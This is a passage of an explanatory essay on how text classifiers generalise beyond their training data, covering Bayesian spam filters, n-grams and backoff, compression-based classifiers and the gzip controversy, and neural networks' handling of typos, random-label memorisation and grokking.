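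Graham reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and flagged no legitimate ones. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) gives figures for a revised version, which missed 4 of about 1,750 spam messages in one month, a recall he put at 99.75%. It also flagged five of about 7,740 legitimate emails, or 0.06%, excluding some debatable cases, but he warned that the sample was too small to trust. The recall figure comes from mail as it arrived, which is a better test of new spam than a random split. But it is one person's mail, and he recommended adding each deleted spam message to the training data, so he was probably updating the filter as he went.

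An earlier naive Bayes filter, by Pantel and Lin, caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives. Graham, whose own filter did better, attributed the difference mainly to their filter ignoring headers, and partly to its small training set of 626 messages. The two filters ran on different mail, so we can't tell from these figures which design is better.

Graham's examples show how much a message's score depends on the single words it shares with the training mail. One untypical spam message scored 0.9027, barely over the threshold, partly because it contained the word "republic". That word had a spam probability of 0.99, mostly because it appears in scams about Nigerian bank accounts. Another spam message got past the filter because it contained "perl", "python" and "morris". Those words counted as signs of legitimate mail because Graham is a programmer with a friend called Morris.

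### Longer n-grams

Unlike single words, longer n-grams let a model score "free" differently in "free prize" and "room free". In Graham's mail, "offers" had a spam probability of 0.96. He expected "special offers" to have a probability of 0.99 and "approach offers", as in "this approach offers", to have one of 0.1 or less.

The cost is that more of the fragments are new. T2 shows this on a small scale:

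| Fragment length | Fragments in T2 | Found in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 5 | 5 |
| 2 words | 4 | 3 |
| 3 words | 3 | 1 |
| 4 words | 2 | 0 |
| 5 words | 1 | 0 |

At five words the fragment is the whole message, and the model has become an exact-match lookup table.

Larger collections have the same problem. *N-Gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter, uses the example of Shakespeare's works, which contain 884,647 words, 29,066 of them different. About 844 million word pairs are possible, so the works can contain at most about 0.1% of them. Most of the missing pairs are nonsense, so a fairer measure is how many fragments of real new text are missing. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) reports that 6% of the word pairs and 31% of the three-word fragments in held-out Wikipedia articles did not appear in 103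 million words of training text. *Similarity-Based Approaches to Natural Language Processing* reports that 41% of the three-word fragments in test text from the *Wall Street Journal* were missing from 40 million words of training text. In both cases the training and test text came from the same source, so a distribution shift would probably raise these shares.

Adding phrases to spam filters has had mixed results. Androutsopoulos and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sahami and others added hand-picked phrases such as "be over 21" to a naive Bayes filter. Precision rose from 97.1% to 97.6% and recall stayed at 94.3%, but the test set had only 251 messages. Hovold, in *Naive Bayes Spam Filtering Using Word-Position-Based Attributes*, reports that n-grams longer than one word can improve a filter. But Kanaris, Kanaris and Stamatatos (2006), in *Spam Detection Using Character N-Grams*,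 considered the results for word n-grams discouraging and blamed the number of rare word combinations.

### Backoff

The general way to handle missing fragments is backoff, in which the model uses the longest fragment that has a count. Backoff comes from language models, which estimate the probability of each word given the words before it. A spam filter can train one such model on spam and another on legitimate mail, then compare the probabilities they give to a new message.

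*N-Gram Language Models* describes a simple version called "stupid backoff", which multiplies the estimate by a fixed weight, usually 0.4, each time it drops a word. Here is how it scores the last two words of T2, "pills" and "now", using the word before each. The single-word estimates are the smoothed ones from above, because unsmoothed estimates would bring back the zeros at the last step.

- **"pills" after "free".** In spam, "free" occurs twice and "pills" follows it once, so the estimate is 1/2. Legitimate mail has no "free pills", so the model backs off to "pills" alone, and the estimate is 0.4 × 1/25 = 0.016. The ratio is 31 to 1 in favour of spam, compared with 2.2 to 1 for the single word.
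- **"now" after "pills".** Neither class contains "pills now", so both models back off. The estimates are 0.4 × 3/23 = 0.052 for spam and 0.4 × 2/25 = 0.032 for legitimate mail. The weights cancel, and the ratio is 1.6 to 1, the same as for the single word.

The model uses a phrase's estimate if the phrase appeared in training, and otherwise does no worse than a model that uses single words. But it is much too confident, because it treats a phrase seen once as reliable evidence. For the whole of T2, the ratio is about 216,000 to 1, based on four training messages. More careful methods lower the estimates for phrases with small counts. Another option, interpolation, always takes a weighted average of the estimates for longer and shorter word sequences.

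Graham's revised filter uses a form of backoff that he called "degeneration". The filter treats "free", "FREE", "free!" and "free" in the subject line as different words, which increased its vocabulary from about 23,000 to 187,000 and made unseen words more common. If "free!" in a subject line has no count, the filter looks up "free" in a subject line (0.98), "free!" elsewhere (0.92) and plain "free" (0.65), and uses the value farthest from 0.5. The finer distinctions also led the filter to flag a legitimate email from Egypt written entirely in capitals, because the capitalised words made it look like a Nigerian scam. Graham noted that the 2002 version, which ignored case, would have delivered it.

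Backoff also works on a very large scale. *Infini-gram* (2024) uses n-grams with no fixed maximum length. To predict a word, it finds the longest run of immediately preceding words that occurs anywhere in a collection of more than a trillion words and word pieces, and counts what followed that run.

### Character n-grams and respelled words

Backing off to single words does not help with T3, because "cla1m", "fr3e" and "pr1ze" did not appear in the training data either. Spammers can choose from many such spellings. Bratko (2006), in *Fighting spam with data compression models*, cites an estimate of about 1.3 × 10²¹ readable ways to write "viagra". *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026), a study of phishing by text message, tested two classifiers that rely on weighted word counts on messages in which letters had been replaced with lookalikes. At the highest intensity of replacement,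 their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, fell by 95% and 99%.

Character n-gram models use short runs of characters instead of whole words. S1 contains 23 three-character runs, counting spaces. T3 changes three characters, and each change alters three runs, so 14 of the 23 remain, including "cla" and "ze" with the space after it. Naive Bayes on these runs, again with add-one smoothing and equal priors, gives T3 odds of about 1,800 to 1, compared with 1.8 to 1 using words. These odds are inflated because the runs overlap and so are far from independent, but the model now has evidence beyond "your" and "now". T5 is still classified as legitimate, at 0.02 to 1.

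Pampapathi, Mirkin and Levene, in *A Suffix Tree Approach To Email Filtering*, built a filter that uses runs of many lengths. It stores every run of up to eight characters from each class in a suffix tree, where each path from the root spells out a run and each node records how often that run occurred. To score a message, the filter starts at each character in turn, follows the matching path as far as it goes, and adds points for every character matched. It calculates a total for each class and compares the two. In one of the paper's examples, a word-based filter that keeps the full stop treats "medica.tions" as a new word, but the suffix tree still matches "medica" and "tions". In another, "Vi.agr.a", the tree can match only short pieces such as "agr".

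The filter's accuracy depends heavily on the maximum fragment length. In one test on equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages, a maximum of two characters gave a false positive rate of 58.75%. With a maximum of four, the false positive rate was 0.25% and the filter missed 4% of the spam. With a maximum of eight, the rate was 0.75% and the filter missed 1.5% of the spam.

The researchers then compared the suffix tree filter with word-based naive Bayes on spam that had already got past another filter, nearly all of it disguised. When the legitimate mail came from a linguistics mailing list and outnumbered the spam five to one, naive Bayes missed 30% of the spam and the suffix tree missed 1%. Part of the gap came from the choice of threshold. With the best threshold for each filter, chosen after seeing the results, naive Bayes missed only 1.5% of the spam but flagged 5.5% of the legitimate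 mail, while the suffix tree made no errors. When the legitimate mail included newsletters and other messages that resemble spam, and there was as much of it as spam, naive Bayes at the standard threshold caught 99.5% of the spam and the suffix tree caught 95%. But naive Bayes flagged 16.5% of the legitimate mail, and the suffix tree flagged none.

These tests split the data at random, so the training data contained disguised spam from the same period as the test data. The results show that character fragments help detect spam with familiar kinds of disguise, but they are weaker evidence about new kinds. The suffix tree also needed hundreds of megabytes of memory and up to 2.5 seconds per message, compared with 40 megabytes and about 10 milliseconds for naive Bayes.

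Other work also favours characters, including *Spam filters* (2003), which compared letters with words directly, and *Spam Filtering using Inexact String Matching*. An often-quoted comparison by Kanaris and colleagues is less convincing than it looks, because the two filters also differed in learning algorithm and number of features. On Ling-Spam, the filter using runs of four characters and 3,500 features reached 98.5% recall and 99.6% precision, against 82.4% and 99.0% for naive Bayes with words and 100 features. Pampapathi and colleagues got 99.2% recall and 97.1% precision on the same collection from naive Bayes with an unlimited vocabulary of words, so much of the gap in recall probably doesn't come from using characters.

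Prediction by partial matching, a compression method, combines backoff with character n-grams by backing off from longer runs of characters to shorter ones.

### Expressions that share no fragments

None of these methods works on T4. "Free" and "complimentary" share no pair of consecutive letters, and neither do "prize" and "gift". Using runs of three characters lowers the odds of spam for T4 from 0.54 to about 0.15, because the only informative runs it shares with the training data come from "for".

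A model that scores fragments by their counts in each class cannot use evidence about one expression to score another that shares no fragments with it, so it must learn each one separately from labelled examples. If a user reports T4 as spam, the model adds a spam count for "complimentary" and begins to treat the word as evidence of spam. A thousand more spam messages offering a "free prize" would not strengthen that evidence. More data helps by making it more likely that a labelled example already contains the expression.

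Counts can link such words if the counts also draw on text without class labels. *Similarity-Based Approaches to Natural Language Processing* describes models that use a large body of text to find words with similar patterns of use, then estimate the probability of an unseen word pair from pairs containing similar words. One version improved on a standard backoff method, but the overall gain was modest because few of the word pairs were unseen. A spam filter could in principle use the same method to treat "gift" like "prize", even if no labelled message contained "gift". Neural language models take this further by giving similar internal representations to words that occur in similar contexts, as *N-Gram Language Models* explains.

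## Does a model that compresses text well also classify new text well?

A compressor gives shorter codes to text that its model predicts well, so compressors can be used to filter spam. A developer trains one on spam and another on legitimate mail, and the filter gives each new message the label of the compressor that encodes it in fewer bits. Such filters have done well on real mail. But a model's success at compressing text from one source is weak evidence that it will handle text from another source well.

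### Code length and probability

The link between compression and prediction comes from the information theory that Claude Shannon published in 1948. If a model assigns probability P to a text, the ideal code for that text is −log₂ P bits long. A text with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 takes 3, and one with probability 1/1,000,000 takes about 20.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes arithmetic coding, a method that encodes a whole text to within two bits of the ideal length, −log₂ P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the text. The program starts with the interval from 0 to 1. For each character, it keeps a fraction of the current interval equal to that character's probability. The final width therefore equals P, and the code is a binary number that identifies the final interval. A filter can skip the encoding,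 because it only needs to compare −log₂ P for the two classes.

Naive Bayes with equal priors is already a classifier of this kind. With the smoothed word probabilities from the small corpus, T2 ("claim your free pills now") takes 16.45 bits under the spam model and 21.22 under the legitimate one. The difference is 4.77 bits, so the odds of spam are 2 to the power of 4.77, or 27 to 1, as before. Compression research adds better models of text, which take account of the preceding characters.

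### Prediction by partial matching and dynamic Markov compression

Bratko, Cormack and colleagues (2006) tested two such models in *Spam Filtering Using Statistical Data Compression Models*. One, prediction by partial matching (PPM), predicts each character from the characters just before it, up to six in their filter. It finds the longest run of those characters that also appears in its training text and counts what followed. It reserves some probability, called the escape probability, for characters that never followed that run, and backs off to shorter runs to divide that probability among them. If even single-character counts don't help, it treats all characters as equally likely.

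In their version, the model subtracts half an occurrence from the count of each different character that followed the run, and the subtracted amounts make up the escape probability. In the spam of the small corpus, "fr" occurs twice and "e" follows it both times, so "e" gets a probability of (2 − 0.5)/2 = 0.75 and the escape gets 0.25. An "e" after "fr" then takes 0.4 bits. The "3" in T3's "fr3e" takes 2 bits for the first escape, plus the bits needed to encode "3" with shorter runs. The next few characters also need many bits, since no stored run contains a "3", but the number falls once the text returns to familiar runs. The legitimate model also needs many bits for digits inside words, so the label depends mostly on the undamaged characters.

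Dynamic Markov compression (DMC) predicts text one bit at a time. Its model is a network of states, each with one arrow for 0 and one for 1. The program counts how often the text follows each arrow and uses these counts to calculate the probability of the next bit. When the text often reaches a state by one particular arrow, the program copies the state for that arrow alone and then keeps separate counts for the copy and the original. This lets the model distinguish longer histories where it has enough data.

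### Updating the model within a message

An ordinary compression filter keeps its spam and legitimate-mail models fixed while it scores a message. Bratko and colleagues proposed a variant based on the minimum description length principle, which prefers the explanation that gives the shortest total description of the data. Their filter calculates how many extra bits it would take to add the message to the spam collection and to the legitimate one, divides each figure by the message's length, and chooses the class with the smaller increase. In practice, the only change is that each model updates its counts after every character of the message.

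Updating the counts while reading a message gives repeated evidence less weight. Bratko and colleagues note that naive Bayes could do this too. Suppose a message contains "free" three times. With fixed counts from the small corpus, each occurrence multiplies the odds of spam by 3.26, for a total factor of 35. If both classes add the word to their counts after each occurrence, the factors are 3.26, 2.17 and 1.80, for a total of 13. Bratko and colleagues give the example of a researcher who receives a lot of spam for prescription drugs and then a genuine email about using machine learning to discover drugs. By the tenth "medicine" in that email, the word is no longer surprising for legitimate mail.

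This variant did better for both models on each of three collections. On the smallest collection, PPM's AUROC rose from 0.9965 to 0.9985. On the largest, DMC's AUROC barely changed, from 0.99986 to 0.99987. Most of the gain came from fewer gross errors, such as legitimate messages with very high spam scores. These errors matter most when the threshold is strict.

### Results on streams of mail

In their main tests, Bratko and colleagues presented the messages in the order they arrived. The filter scored each message, received the correct label, and updated its models before the next one. This is closer to real use than a random split, though it assumes the user corrects every error immediately.

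The largest collection, the TREC public corpus, has 92,189 messages. The legitimate messages were sent to employees of the energy company Enron over one year, and the corpus's creators added about 50,000 spam messages, altered to look as if the same people had received them in the same period. The MrX collection has 49,086 messages, which one user received over eight months. The SpamAssassin collection has 6,033 messages from a mailing list for software developers. The researchers compared six open-source spam filters with the compression models, using the variant that updates within a message. The table gives the share of spam that each missed when its threshold was set so that it wrongly marked 0.1% of legitimate messages as spam.

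| | TREC | MrX | SpamAssassin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMC | 1.17% | 5.08% | 48.86% |
| PPM | 1.78% | 9.72% | 38.67% |
| Best of the six other filters | 2.56% | 3.90% | 24.77% |
| Worst of the six other filters | 6.92% | 15.54% | 92.73% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, both compression models beat all six filters on TREC, but at least one filter did better on each of the other collections. The TREC result is the most reliable because 0.1% of its legitimate mail is 39 messages, compared with nine for MrX and four for SpamAssassin. At the stricter rate of 0.01%, one filter beat both compression models on TREC, missing 7.81% of the spam against 9.89% for PPM and 14.47% for DMC. By AUROC, DMC ranked first and PPM second on TREC, DMC first and PPM fourth on MrX, and PPM first and DMC second on SpamAssassin.

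Working with characters explains only part of this success. In two other collections of messages, numbers replaced the words for privacy, so a model could learn nothing from spelling. The compression models still did better than nearly all the other methods. Bratko and colleagues attribute this to the models predicting each word from the text before it instead of treating words as independent.

The advantage is less clear outside spam filtering. Bratko and colleagues trace the method to work by Frank and others in 2000, who found PPM about as accurate as naive Bayes on news articles and less accurate than support vector machines, another standard classifier. In the tests on mail streams, the filter also received constant corrections, so the results don't show how well it would do on a new source without them.

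### Random noise and deliberate attacks

Bratko and colleagues argued that compression models should be hard for spammers to defeat. They tested this by replacing randomly chosen characters in the subject and body of the SpamAssassin messages with random letters, digits and punctuation, at rates of up to 20%. At 20% a person can hardly read the text, but both models still ranked messages well. The models' advantage over Bogofilter, a word-based filter, was largest when the researchers also removed the other headers, so that the filters could use only the damaged text.

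This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the researchers damaged the training messages as well as the test messages, so both had the same kind of noise. When a spammer starts using a new disguise, his messages differ from the ones the filter learned from. The researchers' changes were also random, whereas a spammer chooses his.

Burago and Lowd (2015) tested changes chosen by an attacker in *Automated Attacks on Compression-Based Classifiers*. They assumed that the attacker has a sample of spam and legitimate mail similar to the training data and can only add text to the end of a message. Their target was a PPM filter with fixed models, which misclassified about 2% of SpamAssassin messages.

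The simplest attack adds random text generated from the model of legitimate mail. In Burago and Lowd's best method, the attacker combines sample messages with his spam and runs the filter on the results. For each run of three characters, he compares what follows it in the messages that pass with what follows it in those the filter blocks. He generates text using only the continuations that are more common in the messages that pass, and favours those with the largest difference. The result is nonsense, but it takes far fewer bits to encode as legitimate mail than as spam.

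The selective attack got every spam message through. It had to add a median of 8% more text and a mean of 11%, while the simple attack needed a median of 70%. Filters that used longer runs of characters were no safer, and with runs of ten the selective attack's median was 7%. For comparison, targeted additions of about 10% were enough to defeat the Nilsimsa digest.

Adding a little text to a spam message is enough to change its classification because the filter compares the total number of bits each model uses to encode the message. Suppose the spam model uses 0.2 fewer bits per character than the legitimate model on a 1,000-character spam message, or 200 fewer bits in total. If the legitimate model uses 2.5 fewer bits than the spam model on each added character, 80 added characters erase this difference.

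Burago and Lowd did not let the filter learn from the attack, and they left retraining for future work. They also did not attack the variant that updates within a message. A filter that received corrections, as in Bratko and colleagues' tests, might soon recognise the added text, although the attacker could also generate new text from an updated sample.

### The dispute over gzip

A nearest-neighbour classifier can also use compression to measure the distance between texts. *Catching the drift* (Delany and Bridge, 2007) did this to filter spam. Storing each message that the filter misclassified helped greatly as spam changed, but increased the number of stored messages by over 30%.

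The idea became widely known through Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *"Low-Resource" Text Classification*. They used gzip, a common compression program that replaces a repeated string with a pointer to its earlier occurrence. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is x followed by y, the distance between them is:

NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

The distance is small when x and y share long strings, because one text then helps to compress the other. The method has no parameters to train.

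Jiang and colleagues compared gzip with BERT on classifying texts by topic. BERT was more accurate on all seven of their ordinary datasets, but gzip was more accurate on all five that they called out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the text on which Google had first trained BERT. These five contained texts in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi, Filipino and Swahili, and Chinese news spelled in Latin letters. The labelled training and test examples for each dataset came from the same source, so the comparison doesn't show how accurately gzip classifies texts that differ from its labelled examples.

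Critics soon found two errors that favoured gzip. The first was in how the researchers' code scored ties. The classifier used the two nearest neighbours, and when their labels differed, as they often did, the code counted the answer as correct if either label was right. A real classifier would have to choose one label without knowing which was right. Sinai (2023) credits Ken Schutte with raising the problem.

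The second error affected the Filipino dataset, where the test examples were identical to the training examples. According to a discussion on the dataset's host page, *Test data split maybe wrong?*, a bug in the script that loaded the data caused this. The maintainers have since fixed it. On the faulty version, a classifier that uses the single nearest neighbour only has to find the stored copy of each test example, as a lookup table does with T1.

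In *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, Opitz (2023) recalculated the results and added two simple methods. One is a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses word overlap and ignores words of three letters or fewer. The other is a linear classifier, which learns a weight for each word. The table shows accuracy on three of the disputed datasets, with all the training data and with five labelled examples per class. The corrected gzip and word-overlap figures use one nearest neighbour, which avoids ties.

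| Dataset | Training data | BERT | gzip, as published | gzip, corrected | Word overlap | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | all | 83.8% | 89.1% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 88.9% |
| Kirundi | all | 87.9% | 90.5% | 85.8% | 87.0% | 89.9% |
| Swahili | all | 89.7% | 92.7% | 85.0% | 84.1% | 89.9% |
| Kinyarwanda | 5 per class | 24.0% | 45.8% | 34.0% | 34.5% | 46.1% |
| Kirundi | 5 per class | 38.6% | 54.1% | 35.0% | 45.1% | 59.6% |
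| Swahili | 5 per class | 39.6% | 62.7% | 42.6% | 53.8% | 63.9% |

With all the training data, gzip's lead over BERT disappears. With five examples per class, gzip still beats BERT in Kinyarwanda and Swahili. But the linear classifier beats both in every row, and word overlap beats gzip in all but one. Word overlap is also faster, taking about five minutes on one large dataset with 100 examples per class, while gzip took nearly 16 hours.

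The paper's first author replied in a blog post under the name bazingagin, calling the combination of gzip and nearest neighbours "overhyped". Bazingagin noted that an appendix had described the rule for ties, but accepted that leaving out the results with random tie-breaking was a mistake. With random tie-breaking and all the training data, gzip remained the most accurate method only on the Chinese news. With five examples per class, it still came first on every dataset except Swahili, according to the post. This conflicts with Opitz's result for Kirundi, where BERT scored higher, though accuracy with so few examples varies a lot between samples.

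Gzip can still beat a pretrained network when there are very few labelled examples and the network has seen little of the language. *Low-Resource Fast Text Classification Based on Intra-Class and Inter-Class Distance Calculation* (2024) describes compression as a relatively uncommon approach to classifying text.

Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that compressors such as gzip capture only similarity of spelling, and so may fail on harder tasks such as recognising emotion. Opitz's test on Twitter messages supports this. With 1,000 training examples per class, gzip correctly classified 56% of messages as positive or negative, compared with 69% for the linear classifier and 50% for guessing. T4 is hard for gzip for the same reason.

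### Better compression and better labels

A classifier's label depends on the difference between two code lengths, so better compression does not always make the label more accurate. If a better model of English shortened T2's code by five bits under both the spam model and the legitimate model, the odds of spam would stay at 27. Jiang and colleagues compared four compressors and found a moderate correlation between how much they compressed text and how well they classified it. But while bz2 compressed one set of news articles to 2.57 bits per character, compared with 3.38 for gzip, it was the least accurate of the four on that set. The researchers suspect this is because bz2 rearranges the characters before compressing them.

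Developers train language models to give high probability to the next word or piece of a word. Delétang and colleagues show that this is equivalent to minimising code length, which is also the objective of a compressor. Researchers also use compression to evaluate language models, and *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) cites evidence that compression correlates with performance on other tasks.

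Strictly, the compressed size should include the model, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes, because nobody can decode the text without it. A lookup table could encode each of the four training messages in 2 bits, but only by storing all four in full, so counting the model's size removes the advantage of memorising. In Delétang and colleagues' tests, Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, but with the parameters included, the total was about 14 times the original size.

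Even a compact model that compresses its training source well may do badly on another source. Training reduces the average code length

Σ P(x) × (−log₂ M(x))

where P(x) is how often text x occurs in the training source and M(x) is the probability that the model gives it. A text that never occurs there has P(x) = 0 and adds nothing to the average, however long its code is. Suppose two spam models encode all the training spam equally well, but one needs 30 bits for T4 and the other needs 60. If the legitimate model needs 45, the first spam model makes the filter flag T4 and the second makes it deliver T4. The code lengths on the training source give no reason to prefer either.

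Delétang and colleagues trained a small network of 3.2 million parameters on the first tenth of a Wikipedia file. It compressed the whole file to 17% of its size, much better than gzip, but more than doubled the size of images and recorded speech. Every compressor must lengthen some inputs, because there are not enough short codes for all of them. Yet Llama 2, also trained mainly on text, compressed the images to 53% of their size and the speech to 23%, slightly better than PNG and FLAC, two formats designed for such data. The researchers attribute this to large models' ability to pick up patterns from the input as they process it.

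Large models still do worse on later text. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured how well 14 language models compressed material from each month between 2017 and 2023. LLaMA, whose training data run mostly to 2020, and Llama 2, whose data run to September 2022, compressed BBC news from before 2020 about equally well. On later articles, LLaMA's compression worsened rapidly, while Llama 2's did so only after its own cutoff. Some of this gap may come from the models having memorised articles rather than from changes in the news. Some of the 14 models compressed text from their training period equally well but differed widely on later text.

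## What does a neural network do with an input unlike its training data?

A neural network converts a message into lists of numbers and combines them to calculate a score. If it uses similar numbers for words with similar meanings, labelled examples containing "free prize" also affect the score of "complimentary gift". It may therefore catch T4, which all the lookup tables and n-gram models missed. But a network can also memorise its examples or rely on short fragments, and high accuracy on the training data doesn't show which of these it has done.

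### From message to score

A typical text classifier works in four steps:

1. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, while rare strings become several shorter ones.
2. The network replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) set by training.
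3. A series of layers updates each token's numbers using those of the tokens around it. In a transformer, the design behind BERT and the GPT models, each layer does this by attention. It calculates a weight for each of the other tokens and adds in a weighted average of their numbers. "Free" can therefore end up with different numbers in "free prize" and "room free".
4. A final linear layer multiplies the resulting numbers by weights and adds them up, along with a constant. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability of spam.

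A tiny network with invented numbers shows how this could work on the small corpus. Each embedding has two numbers, and step 3 only averages the message's embeddings.

| Token | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| free | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| prize | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| complimentary | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| gift | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| meeting | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| noon | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| room | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| all others | 0.0 | 0.0 |

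Let the score be 10 times the first average minus 10 times the second, with a constant of zero. The network then labels all four training messages correctly, and gives these results on the test messages:

| | Averages | Score | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.38, 0.02 | 3.6 | 97% |
| T2 | 0.20, 0.02 | 1.8 | 86% |
| T3 | 0, 0 | 0 | 50% |
| T4 | 0.21, 0.04 | 1.75 | 85% |
| T5 | 0.20, 0.34 | −1.4 | 20% |

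T4 scores almost as high as T2 because "complimentary" and "gift" have nearly the same embeddings as "free" and "prize". The four training messages could not have produced those embeddings, since they contain neither "complimentary" nor "gift".

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The embeddings usually come from pretraining, in which a developer trains the network to predict the next token or a hidden one in a large amount of unlabelled text. "Free" and "complimentary" both come before words such as "breakfast", "parking" and "tickets", so giving the two words similar numbers helps the network predict what follows. A developer then fine-tunes the network by training it further on labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam or legitimate. The final layer receives similar numbers for "free prize" and "complimentary gift", so what it learns from the first also applies to the second.

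There is good evidence that pretrained networks' predictions reflect similarity of meaning as well as word sequences. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined language models at 1,418 points in their training, using sentences absent from the training data. Models gave a word a higher probability if its meaning was close to that of the words before it, even after allowing for how common the word was and how often it followed the four preceding words. This is a correlation, but the paper also describes an earlier experiment that changed the input. Putting "airplane" before "I want to become a" made BERT more likely to fill the gap with "pilot", while an unrelated word such as "table" did not.

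Similar embeddings don't guarantee the right label. The network could score a hotel's legitimate email to its guests about a complimentary gift much like T4. Fine-tuning might instead make the network rely on a surface cue, such as the word "now", which ends both S1 and S2 but is missing from T4.

Instead of fine-tuning a model, a developer can put a few labelled examples in its input, which is called prompting. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, compared the two methods on film reviews, using three small GPT-2 models. When they changed the label words from "positive" and "negative" to "good" and "bad", accuracy fell sharply with prompting but stayed high after fine-tuning. This is weak evidence, because the prompted models were only 49% to 54% accurate before the change, about the same as guessing between two classes.

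### Respelled words

Respelling can undo the benefit of pretraining. The tokenizer has no single token for "fr3e", so it might split it into "fr", "3" and "e". These pieces occur in many unrelated words, so their embeddings carry little information about free offers. In the miniature network, their embeddings are all zeros, and the network can't classify T3. A real network is more likely to classify it correctly, because its later layers can combine the pieces and its pretraining text probably included many misspellings.

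In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured how typos affect a network's internal numbers. They trained a small version of GPT-2 from scratch on children's stories generated by GPT-4, which should contain essentially no typos. Each token was a single character, so a typo could not change how the tokenizer split the text. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's internal numbers as a combination of a few features out of several thousand.

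The researchers added one typo per word to a growing share of the words, by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one from a nearby key, or changing capitals. As that share grew, the number of different active features rose almost linearly. When every word had a typo, it was nearly 30% higher than for clean text. A score based on the active features and the autoencoder's errors could also distinguish clean stories from altered ones, with an AUROC of 0.815 when 20% of words had typos and 0.999 when 80% did.

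Typos also reduced the accuracy of larger models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. With typos in 5% of the words in the questions, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. In most of its written reasoning, GPT-5-thinking-nano seemed to have detected the typo. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may be less affected.

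Llama's drop is probably a poor guide to how it handles new text. Suresh and colleagues repeated the test on MMLU-CF, a version of MMLU designed to exclude questions that models may have seen in training. Typos in 75% of the words reduced Llama's accuracy there from 53.7% to 46.3%, and GPT-4o mini's from 65.3% to 59.5%. On the original questions, Llama lost about twice as much accuracy with typos in only 5% of the words. One possible reason is that Llama had memorised some of those questions and a typo disrupted the match, much as it would in a lookup table.

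It is also unclear whether the extra features cause the errors. Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama so that its features for error-filled speech transcripts became more like those for the correct text. It then answered 58.3% of questions about the transcripts exactly right, up from 49.5%. But its score on the correct text rose almost as much, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so the fine-tuning may have improved question answering in general. In addition, the typos in the MMLU tests were in random words, whereas T3 alters the words that suggest spam.

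### Memorising random labels

A network's weights can reproduce the labels of its training examples as a lookup table would, even though the network doesn't store the examples. The best-known demonstration is in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), where Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. A network with about 1.65 million weights still learned to reproduce the random labels of all the training images. Its accuracy on test images was 9.8%, about what guessing would give. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images, but it classified 85.8% of the test images correctly.

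The result also held on ImageNet, a much larger dataset, where another network fitted 95.2% of a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples of d numbers each. If each of the four training messages in the small corpus is represented as counts of the 14 different words, 2 × 4 + 14 = 22 weights are enough to reproduce any labelling of them.

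Networks can also memorise some examples while learning a pattern from others. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, training accuracy stayed at 100%, and test accuracy fell gradually as they randomised more. So a spam filter could learn a useful rule from most of its mail and still memorise the messages that users had labelled wrongly.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the usual theories could not explain why networks generalise, because those theories relied on limits to what a network could fit. Techniques meant to discourage memorising, such as weight decay (which shrinks the weights during training), helped only modestly, and networks could reach good test accuracy without them.

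*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a 2026 analysis, still takes the experiment to show that the rules available to a network are not all simple, even in practice. This is consistent with Goldblum and colleagues' evidence that networks favour simple patterns, because a network may be able to represent a complicated rule but usually arrive at a simple one when a simple one fits the data. A network that memorises random labels also learns something about the inputs. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training networks on randomly labelled images sometimes helped and sometimes hurt when they were then fine-tuned on new images. It helped because the weights had aligned with the main ways in which the images varied.

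### Grokking

A network can also memorise its examples first and learn a general rule later. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of a table of modular arithmetic and tested them on the missing entries. In arithmetic modulo 97, each result is the remainder after dividing by 97, so 90 + 10 = 3. The researchers represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the networks had to learn from the table how the numbers were related.

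In one experiment, the network trained on half of the division table. It was almost perfect on the training entries within 1,000 steps, but it showed very little sign of generalising to the missing entries until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to become almost perfect on them. The researchers called this delayed improvement grokking. It didn't happen for x³ + xy² + y, where the networks only memorised the training entries within the time allowed, even when they trained on 95% of the table.

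Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the rule that a small transformer learned for addition modulo 113. It works like adding angles on a clock face:

1. The network turns each number a into the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It adds the angles of a and b using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
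3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which has its maximum value of 1 at the correct remainder.

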